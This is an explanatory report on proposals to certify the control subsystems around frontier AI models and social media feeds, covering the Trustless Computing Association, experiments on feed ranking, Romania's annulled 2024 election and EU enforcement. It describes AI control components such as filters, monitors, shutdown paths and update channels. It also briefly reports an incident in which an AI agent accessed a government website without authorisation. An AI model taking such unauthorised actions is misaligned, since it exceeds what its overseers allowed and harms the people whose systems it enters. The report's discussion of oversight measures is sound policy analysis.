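# Certifying the control subsystems of frontier AI and social media feeds

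## What control subsystems are and who proposed certifying them

A control subsystem is the set of components around an AI model or social media feed that grant access to it, filter it, monitor it, log its use, stop it or update it. A feed is the stream of posts that a platform's recommender system selects and orders for a user. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the services built on them. The companies that run frontier AI and the largest feeds generally build and operate these subsystems themselves. The Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva, has proposed that an international body certify the subsystems so that the public and rival governments could rely on them without trusting the companies.

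Suppose a student types a question about a virus into an AI service. Before the question reaches the main model, an access component checks whether the account is in good standing and what it may use. A filter, often a smaller AI model, scores the question for signs of misuse and may refuse it. If the question passes, the main model drafts an answer, and a second filter may check the draft before the student sees it. A logging component stores some record of the exchange, and a monitor may compare it with the account's earlier requests and alert staff. The operator can also use an update mechanism to replace the model or loosen either filter overnight without the student noticing.

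A post takes a similar route into a feed. The platform checks that the account may post, compares the upload with lists of banned material and runs classifiers for spam or violence. The recommender system then scores the post for each possible viewer. Rules can override the score, for example by reducing an account's reach, keeping a topic away from minors or hiding a post in a country where a court ordered its removal. Staff may also be able to raise or lower a post's ranking by hand. The viewer sees the combined result and cannot tell which parts came from the recommender's ranking and which from a rule.

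The components that serve somebody other than the operator make up the compliance subsystem. They include the block that carries out the court order, which enforces an outside rule, and a log kept for a regulator, which records evidence that the operator obeyed one. An operator has commercial reasons to want a working spam filter but may have none to want a working court-ordered block, so outsiders have the most reason to check the compliance subsystem.

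### Certificates, audits, licences and company claims

*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) is the report of an expert group that Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute set up with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. It defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its personnel, its systems or its products meet specified objective requirements. The body usually issues a mark or label. Certification therefore requires a written standard, a system with defined boundaries and a certifier that the operator does not control.

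The filter that read the student's question can show how certification differs from other kinds of assurance. If the developer announces that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, that is the company's own safety claim, based on a test it chose and ran and a result it decided to publish. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria. The auditor might report that the filter worked as described in March but that staff had switched it off for some customers, and an audit need not lead to a certificate. A certificate reduces the findings to a single conclusion, that a specific version of the filter, configured in a specific way, meets a specific standard. A licence is permission from a public authority to operate, and operating without a required licence is illegal.

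A certificate is easier to use than an audit report but contains less information, so a buyer who sees only the certificate may never learn what the certifier left out of scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* advises companies that buy AI services to get the provider's audit report or certification and then look for gaps that matter to their own use.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a scheme close to a licence, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026. Third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power. The state could block or reverse a model's release if independent assessors judged its risk unacceptable in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. A certificate for a control subsystem would cover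 the machinery around the model rather than the model and what it can do, and operators would need one only if a law, a treaty or a large buyer required it.

Auditability is the property of a system that lets an outsider check claims about it without taking the operator's word. An auditor can complete an audit of a system with very little auditability by reading the documents and interviewing the staff that the operator provides, but the conclusion then depends on the operator's honesty. Two governments that suspect each other probably will not accept that, though two companies with a contract and a common court may.

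The Schwartz Reisman Institute report judged in 2024 that many of the pieces needed to certify AI were in place. There were already experienced certifiers of complex IT and bodies to accredit them, and standards for safety-critical software had a long record of good results. However, demand was weak, and a more serious problem was that some draft standards for managing AI set out how a company should make decisions but not what those decisions should aim at. The group thought that only governments or intergovernmental bodies could legitimately set those aims. It also found no agreed account of who is responsible for what in a layered AI service, so an auditor may not know whom to ask about a given claim. Both problems also apply to control subsystems. For example, someone other than the certifier has to list what a filter should block before the certifier can test whether it blocks everything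 on the list.

### From secure phones to AI controls

The Trustless Computing Association started in 2015 as an Italian non-profit focused on confidential communication and took its present Swiss form in May 2021. According to its *Governance & Transparency* page, four people govern it, including its founder and president, Rufo Guerreschi.

The proposal's ideas date from a 2015 application for European Union research funding. The Trustless Computing Association expanded them in a 2018 position paper and now publishes them as *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, a list of binding principles for any system that seeks its certificate. "Trustless" here means that nobody should have to trust an organisation, technology or person before someone has verified it. Every critical component, from the design of the processor upwards, must have publicly inspectable source designs and undergo expert review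 in proportion to its complexity. A component is critical if proven isolation techniques cannot protect the user from its flaws. Randomly selected citizens would help oversee chip fabrication and server rooms. The association compares this to a well-run election, in which a moderately informed citizen can judge the procedure without being an expert.

The principles also specify the attacker that a certified system must withstand. The short version assumes an adversary willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on corrupting the supply chain, but the full version assumes hundreds of millions. A certifier would have to choose one figure, because it determines how much protection is enough.

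A certified system would also have to give the authorities lawful access. The association's April 2021 paper, *From Crypto AG to cyber democracy, liberty and peace*, calls for a Swiss-based body to certify IT "for both utmost security and legitimate lawful access". Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. The paper's reasoning is that states plant or hoard weaknesses in all IT because they fear losing access to criminals and enemies, and that a well-guarded legal route would remove that motive. But an intelligence service that already has secret access gains little by exchanging it for access that others must approve, and a built-in route for the authorities gives every attacker one more target.

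The association's plans covered social media before they covered frontier AI. In January 2021, after the attack on the United States Capitol, the association's *Why building a new democratic digital media platform is key* urged the European Union, the United States and other democracies to create a body that would build and regulate a new media platform, with its own apps, cloud and devices. That platform was meant to compete with existing ones, whereas the later proposal is to certify the controls of feeds that people already use.

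In June 2021 the Trustless Computing Association completed a statute for its Trustless Computing Certification Body at its own conference in Geneva. The association says this established the body, but its *Trustless Computing Certification Body*, updated in October 2024, still describes the body, more accurately, as a proposal for a new intergovernmental organisation.

Until March 2023 the association planned to begin with Seevik Net, a secure mobile device and network for diplomats, ministers, journalists and others with secrets to keep. Demand for it would pay for a second product, Seevik Controls, for critical systems. The association reversed the order that month, saying that states had proved reluctant to face their own lack of secure international communications and that the rapid advance of AI had created demand for AI systems people could trust. In October 2024 it acknowledged that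 its written plan still focused more on Seevik Net than on Seevik Controls.

In June 2023 the association launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a plan for a global AI organisation whose founding would borrow from the American constitutional convention of 1787. The certification body was to be one of the organisation's three agencies, under the name IT Security Agency. In 2024 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI took over as the main vehicle for this work. Its name refers to the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi (2025) reported on the online forum LessWrong, in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, that the coalition launched on 18 December 2024.

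### Seevik Controls and the problem of rival alliances

The Trustless Computing Association describes Seevik Controls as a base platform, built on the same modular hardware as its secure phone, for five functions:

- compliance systems, which enforce outside rules and record evidence that the operator kept them;
- access controls, which decide who may use or alter the system;
- security monitoring, which looks for intrusion and misuse;
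- firmware upgrade, the replacement of the low-level software inside the hardware, through which an attacker could undo every other safeguard;
- AI value systems.

The last item differs from the others, and the description does not explain it. It most likely means the place where a developer stores the rules and priorities it wants a model to follow. In that case, a certificate could confirm that nobody had tampered with those rules. But no inspection of the surrounding hardware can show whether the model follows them, because that depends on the model itself.

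The association grants that developers protect frontier models with state-of-the-art and even military-grade controls. Its central claim is that the assurance level, meaning the grade of evidence behind a security claim, is too low to inspire equal confidence across rival alliances. A Chinese official might accept that an American company's filters and logs work well, but still be unable to tell whether the logs she receives are real or whether the chips contain a hidden instruction. An American official would have the same doubts about a Chinese company. The association cites no tests of existing controls and no survey of governments, so the claim rests on its plausibility.

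Others may have started from the same point. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a missile banned by treaty, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. The treaty held because each side could inspect the other's output. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, examines how states could use human inspectors, cryptography and specialised hardware to check each other's claims about AI.

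The association wants one device that every side can trust because every side has watched its design and manufacture. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to solve the same problem without such a device. Network taps would record what enters and leaves a data centre. Each side would then bring computers that it alone trusts, rerun the declared work on them and compare the results. Cankaya argues that this requires no mutually trusted chips and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, provided that guards and inspections ensure the equipment is wired correctly. If the design works, it removes much of the need for a jointly certified chip for verifying which computations took place. It would not replace a component that has to refuse a request immediately, since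 rerunning the work reveals a breach only afterwards.

The association's principles may also not fully fit its new purpose. They call for minimal features and performance, and they allow older chip factories if those make closer oversight possible. That suits a device for private messages, and it could suit a component that holds keys, approves updates or signs log entries. The principles are harder to apply to the filters in the student's case, because the filters may themselves be large AI models running on fast modern chips, and nobody can yet review such a model line by line. Cankaya addresses the same problem by separating the fast hardware from a very small trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Seevik Controls would probably need a similar split.

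### What exists and what does not

The association has built a proof-of-concept of the mobile device, two millimetres thick and meant to fit in a wallet or on the back of an ordinary phone. It demonstrates the communications half of the plan. A start-up, TRUSTLESS.AI, began work on early devices in 2019 and has since closed. In its published accounts of its progress, the association has not reported a prototype of Seevik Controls, a certified system or a member state. In 2024 it was still looking for founding partners, at an average of two million Swiss francs each.

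The Trustless Computing Association's *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* describes a four-page funding proposal that it submitted that year to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, under the joint name of the certification body and Seevik Controls. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for mechanisms on AI chips that could check compliance with agreed rules and resist tampering, with compelling prototypes within twelve months. The fund also accepted design work on paper, which was closer to the association's proposal to develop principles, architectures and governance mechanisms and leave the prototypes to other grantees. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants totaling $4.1 million, the largest being $1.2 million to the engineering firm Amodo Design. The association is not among the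 recipients, although the fund notes that the list covers most of the awards and may not include all of them.

All the claims of official support come from the Trustless Computing Association or its successor, and they are inconsistent. In 2024 the association wrote that nine states and three intergovernmental organisations were "interested to join", and that officials from six states had taken part in its events in 2023. The association's *Traction with nation states* reports that five states took part in those events and twelve more held one-to-one talks, but keeps all their names confidential. It also reports interest from the United Nations International Computing Centre and the International Committee of the Red Cross. A funding appeal by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI cites "extensive interest by 15 nation states". Such interest may amount to a single meeting, and outsiders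 cannot verify claims about unnamed states.

The partners named on the association's *Partners* page are more impressive. They include the cryptography group at KU Leuven, the German research centre DFKI, and the Austrian and Italian bodies that certify secure IT. They joined research proposals in 2015 and 2016, and the association now lists them as past partners. Their participation shows that serious institutions once thought the work on secure communications worth a joint application, but it is not evidence of support for Seevik Controls, which became the priority seven years later.

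The proposal appears to have made no progress since the end of 2024. It had called for a limited number of states, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs to be the certification body's first founding partners. Guerreschi has put his effort into a campaign for an AI treaty led by the United States and China. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wrote on its fundraising page that in late 2025 it had shifted from approaching many states to persuading a few people with influence on President Trump. By autumn 2026 the coalition was spending about $7,500 a month, had one full-time director and was holding private consultations in Washington. Its updates on that page mention neither the certification body nor Seevik Controls. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about the same campaign, Guerreschi mentions the Trustless Computing Association only in the paragraph about his own career.

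## Why social media feeds are called society-critical

A system is society-critical if its failure or capture could damage public life, even if it injures nobody directly. The proposal to certify control subsystems covers the largest social media feeds as well as frontier AI. The Trustless Computing Association classes feeds as global "highly-critical infrastructure" whose compromise could seriously damage peace and democracy, and it puts frontier AI one grade higher. It offers no evidence for either grade. Other writers have made the case about feeds in more detail, though few use the term "society-critical".

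### From reach to collective harm

Social media feeds are called society-critical in part because they reach so many people. TikTok has 170 million users in the European Union, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) argue that such wide use creates risks of its own, because many small decisions about what to show people can add up to a large effect on a society.

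Social media feeds are called society-critical because their operators control what a large number of people see. Reach alone proves little, since a weather app may have as many users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that the same people would see on X with and without the ranking algorithm. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. TikTok's algorithm determines far more of what people watch than the algorithms on other platforms do, according to *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025).

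Outsiders cannot easily check how an operator uses this control. Each user sees only her own feed, whereas newspaper readers all see the same front page and can compare it with a rival's. When a topic vanishes from her feed, a user cannot tell whether the public lost interest or an engineer changed a setting. Söderlund and colleagues add that the platforms' terms of service have hampered independent research.

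The argument ends with harm to a whole society. If a feed reaches 40% of voters and a ranking change moves 1% of those voters from one candidate to her rival, the gap between the two shifts by 0.8 percentage points, which can decide a close election. The voters who switched would not notice any injury, and people who had never used the app would live under the same government. Lawsuits work badly here because no individual victim can show what they lost.

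Television also reaches many people, and its editors choose what they see. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights observed that the internet and social media lacked the synchronicity and impact of broadcasting. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recalls this in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Feeds have grown a great deal since then. A regulator can also record and replay a broadcast, which nobody outside the company can do with millions of personal feeds. So the case for treating feeds differently depends mostly on the hidden ranking, and on whether ranking changes what people think or do.

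### Why safety engineering leaves feeds out

Social media feeds fall outside one standard engineering definition of safety-critical systems, which covers those whose failure might endanger life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, criticise this definition because it counts only the harm a system does when it fails, and because it leaves out psychological harm and any harm that is less than severe. A feed that keeps an anxious teenager scrolling until three in the morning has not failed in the engineering sense, because its designers optimised it to hold attention.

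Millar and Heppner propose calling a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its makers intended. They compare feeds with vaccines, which nobody may test on an unsuspecting public. One of their examples is an experiment, published in 2014, in which researchers reduced the number of cheerful or gloomy posts in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users to see whether moods spread. The researchers relied on the site's general terms of use for consent.

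That experiment supports the point about reach better than the comparison with medicine. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, which is too little to matter to any one person. The experimenters calculated that an effect of this size would still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across all of Facebook. The evidence on Instagram is harder to interpret. In Meta's internal research, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse, but such a survey cannot show how the same girls would have felt without the app.

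The wider definition sets no threshold for a "significant" risk, so it could cover much of advertising and television. It also still concerns individual wellbeing. It would therefore exclude a feed that swung an election without harming anyone's wellbeing, although Millar and Heppner do mention damage to elections as a risk to whole populations. The label "society-critical" covers harms of this kind.

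The label also mixes two dangers that need different remedies. An intruder, a government or a rogue employee might take control of a feed, or the feed might do harm while working as its owner designed it. The Trustless Computing Association writes about compromised systems, so its proposal mainly addresses the first danger. A certificate that nobody has tampered with a ranking system does not prevent harm from the approved ranking itself.

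### How European law brings feeds in

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, largely relies on user numbers instead of defining what counts as critical. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, qualifies as "very large" and takes on the strictest duties. Söderlund and colleagues list Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube among the social media platforms above this threshold. The European Commission, which supervises them, can designate a platform without proving that it has harmed anyone.

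Article 34 then requires the operator to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The article does not define "systemic" in general terms. It lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
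- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The operator must consider how its recommender system contributes to each risk, and whether fake accounts or automated tools could exploit the service. Article 35 requires the operator to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and independent auditors check compliance every year. The second and third groups of risks come close to the idea of a society-critical system, because they include harm that can occur without any individual user being harmed.

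A count of users across the EU is easy to apply but crude. Romania has about 19 million people, so a platform used by every Romanian and nobody else would fall far below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't determine how strong a platform's controls should be. Two platforms with 50 million users face the same legal duties even if one carries mostly political news and the other mostly recipes, and the law relies initially on each operator's own assessment to distinguish them.

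The European Parliament also tried to place the recommender systems of very large platforms in the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act, but the final text left them out. According to Söderlund and colleagues, the act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, partly because of those models' reach. The EU therefore regulates the largest feeds and frontier AI under different statutes for overlapping reasons.

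### Experiments on ranked feeds

The largest experiments on feeds and politics took place during the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of consenting users. In one study, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved people from ranked to chronological feeds for three months, with samples of about 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet the researchers detected no change in participants' political knowledge, how far apart they stood on issues or how much they disliked the other party. In companion experiments on Facebook, the team removed reshared posts or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and again found no effect on polarisation.

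These results are the best evidence against the society-critical label, but they have limits. Three months on a different feed may not undo the effects of years on the old one. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily adjusted its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have contained less of it than usual.

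Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Because some participants had used the ranked feed beforehand and others had not, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who kept the feed they had.

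| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people in the comparison) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people in the comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
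| Followed a conservative account (smaller samples) | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

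The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people began following while the algorithm was on. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and some participants began to follow conservative activists. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts. That would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched ranking off at Meta.

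The explanation is plausible but unproven. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. They had to choose it actively, so they may react differently from other users to new material. The sample was also too small to establish differences between groups, although Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change. The experiment provides no evidence about intent. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

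In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately adjusting a feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. This warmed or cooled users' feelings towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The study covered only desktop users who had agreed to install the extension, and it could not show how long the change would last. But it found that moving a few kinds of post is enough to shift hostility in either direction, which makes it more relevant to the danger of capture than a comparison between two ordinary feeds.

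Evidence from TikTok mostly concerns what the algorithm recommends, since researchers have not measured its effect on opinion in the same way. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content* reports 323 experiments with fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia before and just after the 2024 election. Accounts that had first watched Republican material received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that had first watched Democratic material. Such findings may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that attempts to repeat earlier tests of this kind often failed because the platform and its content had changed.

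All these experiments are also limited in what they can show about collective harm, because researchers alter the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If campaigns and newspapers have learned to write angrier posts because ranking rewards them, every participant lives in the resulting political climate, whichever feed they get. A null result therefore cannot rule out a society-wide effect, but no experiment has demonstrated one either. The findings so far support only the claim that ranking can slightly change some people's opinions on some issues.

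### The Romanian election of 2024

Advocates of stricter controls on feeds often cite Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a right-wing candidate whom few Romanians had heard of weeks earlier, won the most votes in the first round of the presidential election. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities published intelligence documents about the social media campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the election. It cited the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI, and campaign money from undeclared sources.

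According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), journalists and Romanian intelligence agencies alleged that coordinated TikTok accounts produced fake engagement, which pushed Georgescu into the app's search suggestions. They also alleged that influencers promoted an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that it was a campaign, and that supporters used the coins and gifts that viewers send during livestreams to amplify political content.

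There is good evidence that people tried to manipulate the platform, but their efforts may have been less impressive than they look from the headline numbers. TikTok (2024) reported a network that eventually came to 27,217 accounts. These accounts posted comments rather than videos, had about three followers each, and mainly promoted a party, the AUR, and Georgescu to a lesser extent. The company believed that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments but did not know who. By early December it had found only one network focused on Georgescu, which operated from Romania and had 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. TikTok has an obvious interest in playing down its own failure, and outsiders cannot check whether it missed other networks.

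The manipulation's effect on the feed is less clear. In a test by the campaign group Global Witness, TikTok's For You feed showed far more material favouring Georgescu than material favouring his rival Elena Lasconi. The DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* leaves open how far manipulators, rather than the choices of ordinary users, caused the difference. Even without manipulation, a recommender system that rewards popularity will promote a candidate whom many people want to watch.

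The evidence is weakest on the most important question, whether the feed changed the result. The investigative outlet VSquare notes that neither the court nor the intelligence documents addressed the effect on TikTok's algorithm or on the vote. The court treated unequal conditions between candidates as sufficient. No experiment on feeds has produced an effect large enough to lift an unknown candidate to first place by itself. However, none has studied a candidate who was new to voters, and opinions about such a candidate may be easier to change.

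The Venice Commission did not judge the facts of the case, but it said that a judge making such a decision must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. Success on social media is not in itself a violation. A preliminary report by the US House Judiciary Committee went much further. According to *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026), the committee used material from TikTok to question the annulment and concluded that the EU, not Russia, had interfered. Like TikTok's public account, that material is weak evidence because it comes from the company whose conduct is in dispute.

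In December 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over election risks. The case covers manipulation of the recommender system and TikTok's handling of paid political content, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. The investigation was still open in February 2026, when a Commission spokesperson called the company "extremely cooperative" (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026).

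Trustworthy records would have helped more here than a stronger filter. Logs of how the feed ranked each video and which accounts had driven its score could show how much of Georgescu's visibility came from fake engagement, though not how anyone voted.

### The findings on addictive design

The European Commission's cases of 2026 concern feeds that work as their owners intend. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, acknowledges that "addictive design" still lacks a precise definition, but describes it as a combination of features, user data and algorithms that keeps people using a service for as long as possible. Endless scrolling removes natural stopping points. The recommender system supplies something interesting at unpredictable moments, which encourages people to continue, much as a slot machine does.

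The Commission has issued three main findings on such designs, all of them preliminary:

- On 6 February 2026 it found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night.
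- On 10 July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".
- On 6 November it turned to the ranking behind TikTok's For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them.

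After a preliminary finding, the company can read the Commission's files and reply. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok immediately said it would contest the February finding. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable and the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic.

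The charges are also narrower than they appear in the headlines. The Commission accuses the companies of failing to assess and reduce a risk, so it does not have to show how many people became addicted. It says it drew on internal company documents, scientific research and interviews with experts. Even if it wins, the decisions would establish a breach of duty but not the size of the harm.

The proposed remedies extend to a feed's ranking signals and business model. In November the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a ranking signal and rely more on users' stated preferences, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*. A senior official admitted that the engagement-based business model was the target. A control subsystem could enforce such a rule, for example by keeping viewing time out of the ranking and logging any attempt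 to restore it. But a certifier has no technical test for whether viewing time should count.

### The free-speech objection

A government that can order changes to how feeds rank posts to protect mental health might also order changes that suit it politically. Calling feeds "critical" makes this easier, because people tend to accept emergency powers over infrastructure that they would reject over newspapers. Romania is an uncomfortable example for supporters of the label, because concern about a feed contributed to an election being cancelled there.

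American law firmly limits how far states can control social media feeds. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, rank or label posts, which supporters defended as protection for conservative speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned the cases on both laws to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority nevertheless explained that when a platform selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, it is engaged in expression that the First Amendment protects. A state may not override those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

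The Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, without any standards of the platform's own. Such an algorithm resembles the engagement-driven ranking that the European Commission criticises. But large platforms generally apply content rules as well, so few real feeds would fit this description completely.

Supporters of certification can reply that they want to check the integrity of a feed without judging which posts deserve attention. A certifier could confirm that only authorised staff can change the ranking, that the system logs each change and that nobody can delete the logs. This answers part of the objection, but in the United States even disclosure requirements can raise constitutional problems. In *Moody* the Court told the lower courts to consider whether making platforms explain each removal would unduly burden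 their expression.

The reply fails once the standard includes political balance. The Venice Commission recommends that states prevent platforms' algorithms from favouring particular parties or candidates, and that independent auditors check the algorithms used in campaigns. An auditor would first need a neutral feed for comparison. X's ranking leans conservative relative to its chronological feed, but a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. A feed that gave every candidate equal space would favour those few people want to watch. Choosing among these baselines is a political decision, and presenting it as a technical standard would hide who made it.

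An international certifier would make that decision even harder. The Trustless Computing Association wants the United States, China and Israel to join its proposed body, and would suspend each country's application until all three had applied. These governments might agree on how to detect an unauthorised change to a feed, but they are very unlikely to agree on what a feed should show about Taiwan or Gaza. A joint standard is therefore probably possible only if it leaves content out.

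### What the label justifies

The society-critical label is a good reason to demand evidence from the operators of the largest feeds. A few companies can change what hundreds of millions of people see, experiments show that some changes shift opinions, and outsiders often cannot tell when a change has been made. That justifies protected logs, strict control over who may change the ranking, and access for independent investigators, particularly around elections. These measures are justified even without proof that a feed has already swung a vote, just as banks keep auditable accounts even if nobody suspects them of fraud. Keeping such records for a feed is a small burden compared with the harm of an election whose result nobody can verify.

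More intrusive measures need separate evidence. Calling feeds society-critical does not establish that any particular design is addictive, ranking unfair or election fit to be annulled by a court. It also does not establish that a feed needs the same assurance level as the controls on a frontier model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The largest effects in the feed experiments are a few percentage points or a fraction of a standard deviation, and people can counter a misleading post by arguing against it, which is impossible with a pathogen. For most feeds, a standard that makes tampering visible soon afterwards may be enough, but a component that guards a dangerous AI capability has to stop misuse before it happens.

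## Which components a certificate would cover

Certifying that a component prevents misuse is harder than certifying that it makes tampering visible, because the components that prevent misuse are often learned models. Conventional code consists of explicit instructions, so a reviewer can read it and, if it is short enough, prove mathematically how it will behave. A learned model consists of numbers, often billions, set by training. Reviewers can test it, but they cannot read it as they would a program. Frontier AI services and social media feeds contain both conventional code and learned models.

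### The components of an AI service

Companies divide the work differently, but a frontier AI service generally needs the eight components in this table.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | Usual construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access checks | Account details, passwords or keys, sometimes identity documents | Permission to use certain models and features, or a refusal | Conventional code, sometimes with a learned fraud detector |
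| Input and output filters | A user's request or the model's draft answer | A risk score, and a decision to pass or block | Learned model, plus a simple rule that compares the score with a threshold |
| Limits on tools and permissions | An action the model proposes, such as opening a file | Approval, refusal or a pause for a human decision | Mostly conventional code |
| Activity monitoring | Many requests over time and across accounts | Alerts to staff and automatic suspensions | Learned models and statistical rules |
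| Logs | A copy or summary of each event | A record that investigators can search | Conventional code |
| Shutdown path | An order from an authorised person or an automatic trigger | A stopped model without access to its tools | Conventional code, hardware switches and staff procedures |
| Protection of model weights | Requests to read or copy the model's files | Access for approved machines only | Conventional code, encryption hardware and physical security |
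| Update channel | A new model, filter or rule, with an approval | A new version in service and a record of the change | Conventional code and staff approval |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other seven components, so a certificate for the filters would be worth little if the weights were easy to steal. The update channel is also important because whoever controls it can replace everything else.

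Limits on tools matter more now that models have begun to act as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that in October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described an incident in Australia in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on a government website without authorisation. A filter that looks for dangerous text may miss such an action.

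Six of the eight components are mainly conventional, and a certifier could examine them much as it examines banking software. The other two, the filters and the activity monitoring, have to interpret what people mean, and nobody has managed to write a complete set of rules for that.

### The stages of a feed

X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, which is rare. X (2026) describes a system that collects posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts that a learned model finds elsewhere, and ranks them all with a model derived from the AI model Grok. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* lists the steps in between, including removing ineligible posts and handling background tasks such as logging. Other feeds appear to have similar stages. In a letter to TikTok's American operator, US Senator Markey (2026) asked separately about candidate generation,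 eligibility filtering, ranking, classification and moderation.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Usual construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate generation | The user's history, the accounts she follows and the pool of available posts | A shortlist of posts | Simple lookup for followed accounts, learned model for the rest |
| Eligibility and moderation filters | Posts, block lists, age settings and labels such as "violent" | A shorter list, with some posts limited in reach | Conventional rules that act on labels, many of them from learned models |
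| Ranking | The remaining posts and the user's history | A score for each post, which sets the order | Learned model that predicts reactions, plus a written formula |
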